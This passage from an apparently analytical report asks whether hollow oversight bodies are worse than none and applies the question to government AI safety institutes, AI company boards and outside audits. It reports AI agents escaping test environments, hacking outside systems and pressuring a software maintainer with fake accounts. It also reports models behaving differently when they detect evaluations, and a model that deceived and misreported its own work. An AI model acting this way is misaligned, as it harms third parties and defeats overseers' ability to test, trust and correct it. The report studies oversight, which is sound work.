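Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture by comparing a captured regulation with no regulation. The same comparison works for an empty overseer, whether or not capture caused its decline, as long as it includes any harm from false assurance.

Suppose an industry would cause 100 units of harm a year if no overseer existed and everyone knew it. With an overseer, people relax and potential harm rises by a fraction *r*. The overseer then prevents a fraction *s* of it:

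Harm with an overseer = 100 × (1 + *r*) × (1 − *s*)

The overseer is worse than none when this exceeds 100, which happens when *r* is greater than *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). The hollow boiler inspectorate stops about 6% of breaches, which puts the threshold at about 6% too, so even a slight loss of caution would make it harmful. For the working inspectorate, which stops about 53%, relaxed precautions would have to more than double the potential harm. Reliance that is usually sensible while a body works therefore becomes dangerous if it continues after the body is hollow.

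The chance of reviving an empty overseer is a reason to keep it. Suppose politicians will eventually want a working inspectorate again, and could restore the old one in a year but would need five years to build a new one. Keeping the hollow body causes extra harm in the meantime, but brings working oversight back four years sooner.

| | Relaxed precautions add 20% | Relaxed precautions add 50% |
|---|---|---|
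| Yearly harm with no inspectorate | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly harm with the hollow one | 113 | 141 |
| Yearly harm with a working one | 56 | 70 |
| Longest wait for political support that justifies keeping the hollow one | About 12 years | About 2 years |

In the first column, the hollow inspectorate adds 13 units of harm a year, and having a working inspectorate four years sooner prevents 176 units. Keeping the hollow one is worthwhile if political support returns within about 12 years. With heavier reliance, that limit falls to about two years.

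Support may never return. Suppose, for the case in the first column, that it either returns after five years or stays away for a full 20-year period. Keeping the inspectorate produces a net saving of 98 units if support returns and a net loss of 260 if it doesn't. The chance of support returning would therefore have to be at least 73% to justify keeping the inspectorate.

The numbers are invented and leave out running costs, but they show why neither side of the argument can be right about every oversight body. Whether an empty body is worse than none depends mainly on how much others rely on it, and on how likely it is to be revived and how soon. These factors can also affect each other. If the body's existence satisfies the public, as Olney expected, politicians will feel less pressure to revive it, and revival will take longer.

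### Abolish, replace, refill or declare

A legislature can reduce reliance on an oversight body without closing it by publicly declaring that the body cannot do its job. If everyone believed the declaration and returned to full precautions, yearly harm in the example would fall to 94. That is less than with no inspectorate, because the hollow one would still stop 6% of breaches. The inspectorate would also keep its powers and records.

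A useful declaration would specify which duties the body cannot perform, since when, and what people should do in the meantime. The body's leaders may be reluctant to admit this, so a legislature's auditor may be better placed to announce it. A certifier can similarly suspend its certificates. RINA stopped all SA8000 auditing in Pakistan within five days of the fire, but a certifier that doubts its subcontractors could act before a fatal disaster.

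Announcing that an oversight body can no longer oversee does not restore oversight. The Merit Systems Protection Board openly stated that it had no members, but this did not get anyone a ruling. An announcement may also embolden firms that behaved well because they feared inspection, although firms that inspectors visit regularly have probably already noticed the decline.

When an oversight body mainly lacks members, staff or money, the best choice is to supply them, provided the government is willing to let the body work. Otherwise, new inspectors may soon be as idle as the old ones.

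Replacement makes more sense when the body's rules, leadership and habits all favour the industry. Carpenter and Moss suggest that where firms have badly weakened a regulation, the remedy may be an entirely new framework, because removing the regulation could give those firms what they wanted. A new agency will not help much if the same politicians make the same demands of it. Carrigan feared this would happen to any successor to the Minerals Management Service.

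Building the replacement before closing the original is safer. Dijkstra and colleagues recount that the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome effectively stopped working in 1939. Governments set up the Food and Agriculture Organization in 1943, and in 1946 agreed to dissolve the old institute and transfer its functions and assets. A regulator being replaced would similarly need to hand over its open cases and inspection records.

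Abolition is appropriate when nobody needs the function any longer, or when many people rely on the body and it is unlikely to be revived. It may also be right when a hollow body prevents others from acting. If a national regulator's jurisdiction excludes state or local inspectors, its inactivity also deprives the public of the protection those inspectors could provide, even if nobody relies on the regulator. Closing it then helps only if the law also gives the inspectors power to act.

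A legislature that is unsure about reviving an oversight body can declare it unable to act and set a date to test it again. If people rely heavily on the body, the date should be soon. If the body still misses most planted faults in that test, the legislature can start replacing it or openly repeal its mandate.

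## Government AI safety bodies

Since 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. An institute might test whether a model would help a beginner make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, put the average institute's budget at $10 million and its staff at a few dozen people. They also point out that these institutes have no mandate to monitor AI systems already in use, such as software that predicts which children are at risk of neglect. An institute that does not monitor them is acting within its mandate, so this gap does not mean it has lost the capacity to oversee.

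The American and British institutes test models but have no legal power over the companies that make them. The European AI Office is also a regulator and can fine companies that break the European Union's AI Act. The table compares the three bodies as of early December 2026.

| Part of capacity | American centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | None over companies | None over companies | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines |
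| Access | Companies cooperate voluntarily | Companies cooperate voluntarily | Legal right to documents, models and source code |
| Resources | Up to $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | 145 staff, about half in the two most relevant teams |
| Understanding | Some evidence, from a chemistry test it helped to develop | Good evidence, from published tests and tools | Partly bought in from outside specialists |
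| Willingness | In doubt since it stopped publishing reports | Good evidence, from reports on its own testing incident | Early evidence, from requests sent within weeks of gaining its powers |
| Effect | Unknown, because its findings are no longer public | Depends on companies and ministers choosing to act | Too early to judge |

The American centre has probably lost some of its capacity. The British government never gave its institute authority over companies, and the European office gained its main powers only in August 2026.

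### The American centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". A bill in the House of Representatives would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

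These names are weak evidence of the centre's capacity. At least one project continued through both name changes. The centre signed the agreement for it under its first name, and the first result was published under the third.

Director turnover is a stronger warning sign. In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his main job. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment was temporary from the outset. If so, his resignation is weak evidence of a dispute. But officials also expected to name a permanent director within weeks, and had not done so more than three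 months later.

#### Reports that stopped

The centre used to publish reports on the safety of particular AI systems. By August 2026 it had stopped, and members of Congress were asking why. It had still not resumed in November, when ABC News published a story about it.

A body without legal powers depends heavily on publishing its findings. The centre cannot order a company to change a model, so its findings have an effect only when somebody else acts on them. Publication lets customers, journalists and legislators put pressure on the company, whereas unpublished findings may reach only the company and the government.

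Nobody outside the government can easily tell whether the centre still tests models as thoroughly as before. No founding statute required it to publish reports, so it could stop publishing them without openly breaking a legal duty. The acting director, staff departures, missing reports and new name are all on the list of warning signs, but a single reorganisation may have caused all of them. They justify an investigation but do not prove that the centre can no longer find dangerous behaviour.

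#### Moving closer to the White House

In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

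Some people think this could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also make private findings more effective. Reuters described the centre as having a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release. If its staff can persuade the president's advisers to stop a dangerous release, that may protect the public better than publishing a report that is ignored.

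Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. The administration may have a motive to do so, because in September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and a report showing that self-policing had failed would embarrass him. This possible motive does not show that anyone has altered a finding.

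The informal arrangement also makes responsibility harder to trace. The centre is formally part of the Commerce Department and its acting director runs NIST, but two White House officials help manage it. In October Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy across the government. If a test produced an alarming result, an outsider would not know which of these people could keep it from Congress.

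#### Money and a place in law

Congress allowed the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed.

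OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That request is consistent with wanting credible tests that reassure customers, but also with wanting what Olney wanted for the railroads, a supervisor that satisfies the public without causing much trouble.

#### Evidence that the centre still works

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. The questions concern knowledge that people could use for good or harm, and measure how much a model would help someone with little training. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly. The best managed about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it.

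DualChem is evidence that the centre had staff who understood the subject and could help design a difficult test. Scale's head of policy said the government chose to start with chemistry. But Scale published the results, and the partnership began in February 2025, so staff who have since left may have done some of the work.

Scale and the centre announced their partnership more than a year before Lutnick invited Kratsios, a former Scale executive, to co-manage the centre, so the partnership is weak evidence of favouritism. An investigator would learn more from how the centre chooses its next partner.

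The centre has lost stable leadership and its public reporting, and possibly some of its willingness to reveal bad news. It has not lost authority over companies, because it never had the power to demand a model or order changes to it. A congressional committee could check whether the centre can still detect problems by asking to see its unpublished evaluations in confidence and comparing them with the last published ones. The committee would need to know which models the centre had tested, how long before release, and whether the companies had changed anything as a result. The problem is secrecy if the evaluations are as thorough as before, but a much greater loss of capacity if there are hardly any.

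### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 by ministerial decision, without legislation, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Companies choose which models to submit, and the Institute cannot make them change a model or delay its release.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses six ways of governing AI, including the Institute, the EU's AI Act and the voluntary promises of AI companies. It rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions drawn from political theory. It rates the Institute as failing on corrigibility, meaning whether an outside body has enough authority to correct, constrain or halt an AI system. It rates the Institute as adequate on accountability and on acting at a suitable level of government, and as strained on legitimacy, resilience and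 protecting people from uncontrolled power.

Rost devised the framework and made all 36 ratings alone, and offers the patterns in them as hypotheses for other raters to test. Another analyst might easily disagree about whether accountability is adequate or strained. The failing grade is harder to dispute because it is based on the Institute's inability to compel a company to do anything. The ratings also do not measure capacity. An institute could be fully accountable to Parliament and still lack the skill to recognise a dangerous model.

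#### What the Institute can do

The Institute is well funded compared with its American counterpart. The Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year. The Institute's published work suggests that it is also skilled. It tests what models can do, attacks them to find weaknesses, checks their safeguards and measures how much more a person can achieve with them.

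That last kind of test, called human uplift testing, is rare. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found it in only two of the 101 laws, strategies and guidance documents they examined. One was the Institute's description of its own methods.

The Institute has also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so that anyone can use it and look for faults. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described models completing cybersecurity tasks that normally require a professional with more than ten years' experience. If models keep improving faster than the people who test them, oversight could fall behind even without a budget cut.

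Some models can also tell when they are being evaluated. Rost cites research in which models did so with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. The nursing home inspectors may similarly have worked more carefully when federal inspectors were watching. A model that passes a test it has recognised may behave differently in real use.

#### The testing incident

In July 2026 the Institute disclosed 19 events across ten test runs in which AI agents had acted against real systems and people. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute said no harm resulted.

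In October the Institute published another study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but it attacked no less often. When they asked the model about such an attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so the lower attack rate may overstate their improvement.

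These publications are fairly good evidence that the Institute is still willing to report bad news. The incident embarrassed the Institute, because the test had run with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It also embarrassed Anthropic, whose voluntary cooperation the Institute needs. An institute that mainly wanted to protect itself or stay on good terms with companies would probably have published much less.

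The incident might have been difficult to keep secret, though, because the software project's maintainer could have spoken publicly and Anthropic published its own assessment. The Institute was also investigating itself, so it chose the questions. The study appeared after the model had been tested and the incident disclosed, so it does not show whether the Institute would publish a finding that threatened to delay a valuable product. The incident also exposed a weakness in how the Institute ran its tests, since an agent reached people who had never agreed to take part.

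#### A loss that outsiders might miss

The Institute could lose access to models without anyone outside noticing. Rost points out that when a company refuses to share a model before release, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. The Institute could keep publishing as many reports while testing fewer of the models that matter most.

Outsiders could check the Institute's capacity to oversee by listing each major model release and asking whether the Institute tested it beforehand, and for how long. If the Institute tested eight of ten major models one year and three of ten the next, but published twelve reports each year, it would look stable judged by its report count, even though its coverage had fallen from 80% to 30%.

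On present evidence, the Institute is weak by design. The government never gave it the authority to stop a release, but the Institute still appears to have the money, skill and willingness to carry out tests. As of early 2026, Parliament had not passed a proposed Frontier AI Bill that would make evaluation compulsory. Because the Institute has no statutory basis, another ministerial decision could again narrow its remit, which changed twice in its first 15 months.

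### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Companies had to follow these rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of the EU AI Office, in order of increasing severity. The Office can require a company to provide documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

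The EU's plans to delay other parts of the Act caused some confusion about when the Office's powers over general-purpose models would take effect. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, included a delay of up to 16 months for rules on high-risk uses of AI, but it did not delay those powers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirmed that they took effect on 2 August as planned.

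#### How the Office has used its powers

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

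Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, linked the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had read the companies' voluntary disclosures and decided they were not enough.

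This is encouraging evidence that the Office is willing to use its powers. A hollow office could have accepted the voluntary documents and announced that it was monitoring the situation. But a request for information is the mildest of the Office's powers, and the companies write the answers. The Office would have a better check if it evaluated the models itself, or compared those answers with records from the organisations the companies' agents had entered.

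*Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (Cyprus News Agency, 4 December 2026), a Reuters item based on a Bloomberg report, stated that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations over the incidents.

A lack of fines in the first few months would be weak evidence that the AI Office is unable to oversee. Christoph compares the Office's enforcement with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect, and later against other platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A working AI Office could easily be just as slow.

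The extent of the Office's authority is also uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. If it does not, the Office never had authority over them, and more staff would not solve the problem.

#### Staff and pressure

In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The two teams closest to this task had 72 people, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, put the number working on enforcement at only about 35.

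The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to those two teams, the total would be 110. In a report, the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, though no formula gives the right number. The Digital Omnibus has also given the Office more to supervise, including some AI products that companies build on their own models, so the Office is at risk of premature load bearing, which means taking on duties before it has the capacity to carry them out.

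Outside specialists can supply some of the missing expertise. Schwab and colleagues note that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has a contract to help the Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. The Office will still need enough knowledge of its own to choose the questions and judge the answers.

Political pressure may be a harder test than staffing. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Most of the leading companies the Office supervises are American. If the Office dropped a strong case after such a threat, without a legal reason, that would suggest it was no longer willing to enforce the rules. So far it has moved in the opposite direction.

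Rost rated the AI Act "strained" for accountability and "adequate" for corrigibility. These ratings cover the whole Act, including the national authorities that enforce much of it, and predate the AI Office's powers. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had named both of the authorities the Act required. That is a serious weakness in the wider system, but it is not evidence that the AI Office has lost capacity. The Office had only just received its main powers, and it started using them within a month.

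### Evaluation bodies in other countries

The British pattern of skilled testing without authority is common. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 "AI middle powers", meaning places that matter in AI policy but have no company building the most advanced models. The 20 include the European Union and countries such as Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. The study did not cover the United States or China, so it does not rate the American centre.

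Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and government websites for rules on general-purpose AI. They read the original texts instead of summaries. For each jurisdiction, they recorded who had to assess serious risks, test models, watch for forbidden uses and report serious incidents. If a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

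The researchers identified 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Only 31 had been created for AI, and nine counted as dedicated AI regulators. Five of those nine had no enforcement powers. Those five, in Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, were institutes or similar bodies set up to evaluate AI.

Of the 31 bodies created for AI, four had enforcement powers on paper. One was the European AI Office, two were in the United Arab Emirates, and the fourth was a Kenyan office that existed only in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions had some kind of evaluation body, but the AI Office was the only one that could act on what it found. The paper also states that no safety or evaluation institute had enforcement powers, which is consistent only if the AI Office counts as a regulator rather than an institute.

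The rules on testing were similarly weak. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions about evaluating or verifying AI, but only six were in binding law. Ninety provided for self-assessment, in which a company or agency checks its own system, and 30 allowed for assessment by an independent third party.

Most government AI safety bodies never had the authority to act, so looking for signs of decline would miss their main weakness. An institute that openly measures risks and advises ministers is doing its stated job, so it is not necessarily an example of isomorphic mimicry (copying the form of a working institution without its function). It would be misleading, though, for ministers to cite such an institute as proof that someone can stop a dangerous model.

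The researchers recorded each body's formal powers but not its staff, budget or technical skill, which limits the study's use for judging capacity. A body with strong powers might have nobody able to use them. Formal powers can also understate a body's influence. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies and agencies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey", even when it is not legally binding. An evaluation body in such a system might get a dangerous model changed without any power to order it. An assessor could find out by checking what companies did after the body's past warnings.

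## AI company boards and outside auditors

Most government AI safety bodies cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The company's own board formally can, because it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss one who disobeys. Directors can also demand documents and question employees. If such a board cannot oversee the company, the problem is probably something other than a lack of formal power. Managers may not tell the board what it needs to know, directors may not want to give up the money a release would bring, or staff and investors may force the directors to back down.

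### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the company. Its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

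The board had the authority to dismiss Altman and was willing to use it, but the decision had no lasting effect. The board may also have lacked access to information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter.

The episode is weaker evidence of what would happen in a dispute over a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Employees who rebelled to keep a popular chief executive might have accepted a delayed product. But knowing what happened to their predecessors may make later directors slower to overrule management.

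### OpenAI's safety teams and safety committee

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to study how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded another team, which advised on readiness for advanced AI, and the team's head, Miles Brundage, left the company.

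Neither team could stop a release, so OpenAI lost researchers and advisers rather than an overseer. Safety researchers who move into product teams may gain influence there. The departures still matter to the board because non-specialist directors depend on employees who can recognise a problem and are willing to report it.

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee is the body that can intervene. Carrier Management (2024) reported that when OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations to the board. That September, OpenAI reorganised it as an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a computer science professor. According to The Decoder, it could now delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. It also receives regular reports on tests of current and future models, and OpenAI said the committee had reviewed the safety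 assessment of the o1 model.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a non-profit foundation. To satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that the committee would belong to the foundation and could require safety measures, including halting a release. Kolter would sit only on the foundation's board and attend the company's board meetings as an observer. Nearly all the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board, so most of the committee's members still helped run the business they were overseeing.

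On paper, the committee has more authority than any of the government institutes except the European AI Office. Evidence that it uses this authority is much harder to find. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its own work. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the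 decision to the press.

Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Stanciuc does not name a decision-maker or mention the board. The best evidence of who decided is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published four weeks before the cancellation, shows that the company was still applying this framework. So management probably shelved the model, perhaps after advice from the group. The committee may have agreed with the decision, or even pressed for it in private, but there is no public evidence that it did either.

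OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that its management will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the decision came the day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected sceptics to call the decision a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

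OpenAI had already taken a similar step that August, when it paused internal work on an earlier Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had also stopped training new models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened. A board that relies on management's reports could not have known any sooner.

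None of these decisions shows what would happen if management wanted to release a model and the committee refused. As long as managers stop dangerous models themselves, a committee with power would look the same as one with none. Minutes from a single disagreement would be more informative than several voluntary pauses, especially if they showed that the committee had kept the model from being released.

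Jackson objects to leaving the decision with OpenAI at all, because the next company may give in to the incentive to release. OpenAI's standard may also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But the model often appeared to know it was in a simulation.

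### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number they could choose was to rise in stages to a majority of the board.

The Trust has used its power to appoint directors. It chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust's choices formed a majority of the board with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

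These appointments show that the Trust is not dormant. But Anthropic's management welcomed the new directors, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees would appoint someone management opposed, or remove a director who always sided with it. The Trust also cannot stop a model release itself. It would have to choose directors willing to overrule the chief executive, and those directors would have to learn of any danger in time. If a model were due for release within days, replacing directors would probably take too long.

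At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, management makes the day-to-day decisions. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They then shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy did not give the trustees a veto.

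#### How shareholders can change the Trust

Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes to the Trust, together with the board or the shareholders. But it also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic described this power as a failsafe because the Trust was experimental. Shareholders could use it to protect the company from incompetent trustees, or to remove trustees who had become inconvenient.

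The protection a supermajority requirement gives the Trust depends on who owns the voting shares. If founders and employees who support the Trust hold enough votes to block a change, outside investors cannot alter the Trust on their own. If a few large investors hold most of the votes, the Trust may last only as long as they allow it to.

Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public, which could change that balance. Over eleven months, it has also made computing agreements worth up to an estimated $517 billion, so a long delay to a model could be very expensive. Its 2026 securities filings are a better place to check the Trust's position than its announcements, because investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus. The important details are the exact supermajority, which shareholders could reach it together, and whether the trustees have a right to advance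 notice. A risk factor warning investors that the Trust may act against their financial interests would confirm that the Trust has legal power, but not that the trustees would use it.

### What an answer to "who can say no?" must contain

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a way to examine such arrangements. They want AI companies to state publicly who inside the company can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An adequate answer has to contain four things:

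- a named person with defined authority, who can later be asked to explain the decision
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened

The requirements are deliberately hard to meet by describing a process. A company can meet the last one by writing "we have not yet stopped anything", but not by publishing a diagram of its committees. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to avoid what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, in which a committee exists but influences nothing.

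| Requirement | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Partly met: Kolter chairs it, but OpenAI has not publicly named who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly met: the trustees are named, but they do not decide on releases |
| Date | Met: power to delay releases since September 2024, confirmed in October 2025 | Met: announced in 2023, first director chosen in 2024 |
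| Number | Not met: Kolter would not say whether the committee had changed any release | Partly met: outsiders can count its directors, but not the decisions they changed |
| Stop used or tested | Not shown: the known stops appear to be management's | Not shown: it has appointed directors but cannot stop a release itself |

Neither body passes, but the table does not prove that either has lost the capacity to oversee. The requirements measure what outsiders can verify, and a committee could be effective while keeping its work secret. A company could meet the requirements more fully next month by publishing records it already has.

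Meeting all four would not be enough either. OpenAI's old board had named directors and used its power on a known date, when it dismissed Altman, but the dismissal failed. An investigator should also ask whether a stop held, for how long, and what happened to the people who ordered it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for the proposal by analogy, with examples including bank supervisors, referees and rocket launches, and accept that their theories do not establish that it would work. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the proposal. They disclose this and ask readers to hold them to the same standard.

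#### Can an unused power deter?

A committee's power to block a release may work even if the committee never uses it. If OpenAI's managers know that the committee would block a dangerous model, they may fix or withdraw the model before the committee sees it. On this view, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra could be a success for the committee even if it never voted. Requiring committees to show that they have blocked a release would then penalise the most effective ones, and might tempt others to block a harmless release to prove that they can.

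Rosenbacke and colleagues partly agree. They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, since many stops may mean that earlier checks are failing. They note that bank supervisors send a thousand letters and warnings for every use of their strongest power. But the warnings work only if the bank believes an order could follow. The Swiss financial regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

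Counting the decisions a committee changes is a better test of whether it is hollow than counting only the releases it blocks. Suppose a working committee blocks only one release in twenty, because managers catch most problems first, while a hollow one never blocks any. The working committee would still go ten releases without a block about 60% of the time, so such a record would raise a 20% suspicion that a committee is hollow only to about 29%. But suppose the working committee also asks for changes to one release in four, while a hollow one never does. The working committee would then go ten releases without changing anything only about 6% of the time, and that record would raise the same 20% suspicion to about 82%.

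A company could publish the number of decisions its oversight committee changed without revealing anything about its models. It could also test the committee's rarely used power to halt a release. Without warning the committee, managers would submit a release file containing a test result that should disqualify the model, while an observer watched. If the committee noticed the result and ordered a halt, the observer could check whether engineers received the order and obeyed it. This drill would test whether the committee can get and understand the information it needs and whether its orders are carried out, but not whether directors would accept a real loss of billions of dollars.

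### Auditing the whole company

Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no leading AI company that had said who outside the company could stop any of its work. Outside auditors could do that only if a law or contract gave them the power, but they could tell boards, regulators and customers whether a company's claims are true.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an ambitious form of outside audit. Brundage is the former head of OpenAI's readiness team. The auditors would use confidential information to check a company's safety and security claims, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can miss a danger elsewhere. Such an audit could establish who shelved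 GPT-6.1 Astra.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced models. The second level requires more confidential access and a broader look at the company, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach it soon. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

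A favourable first-level audit today therefore does not rule out that the company has hidden something important, as Boeing did from the FAA. Audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when a key condition changes, for instance because the company has altered the model.

#### Who would audit the auditors

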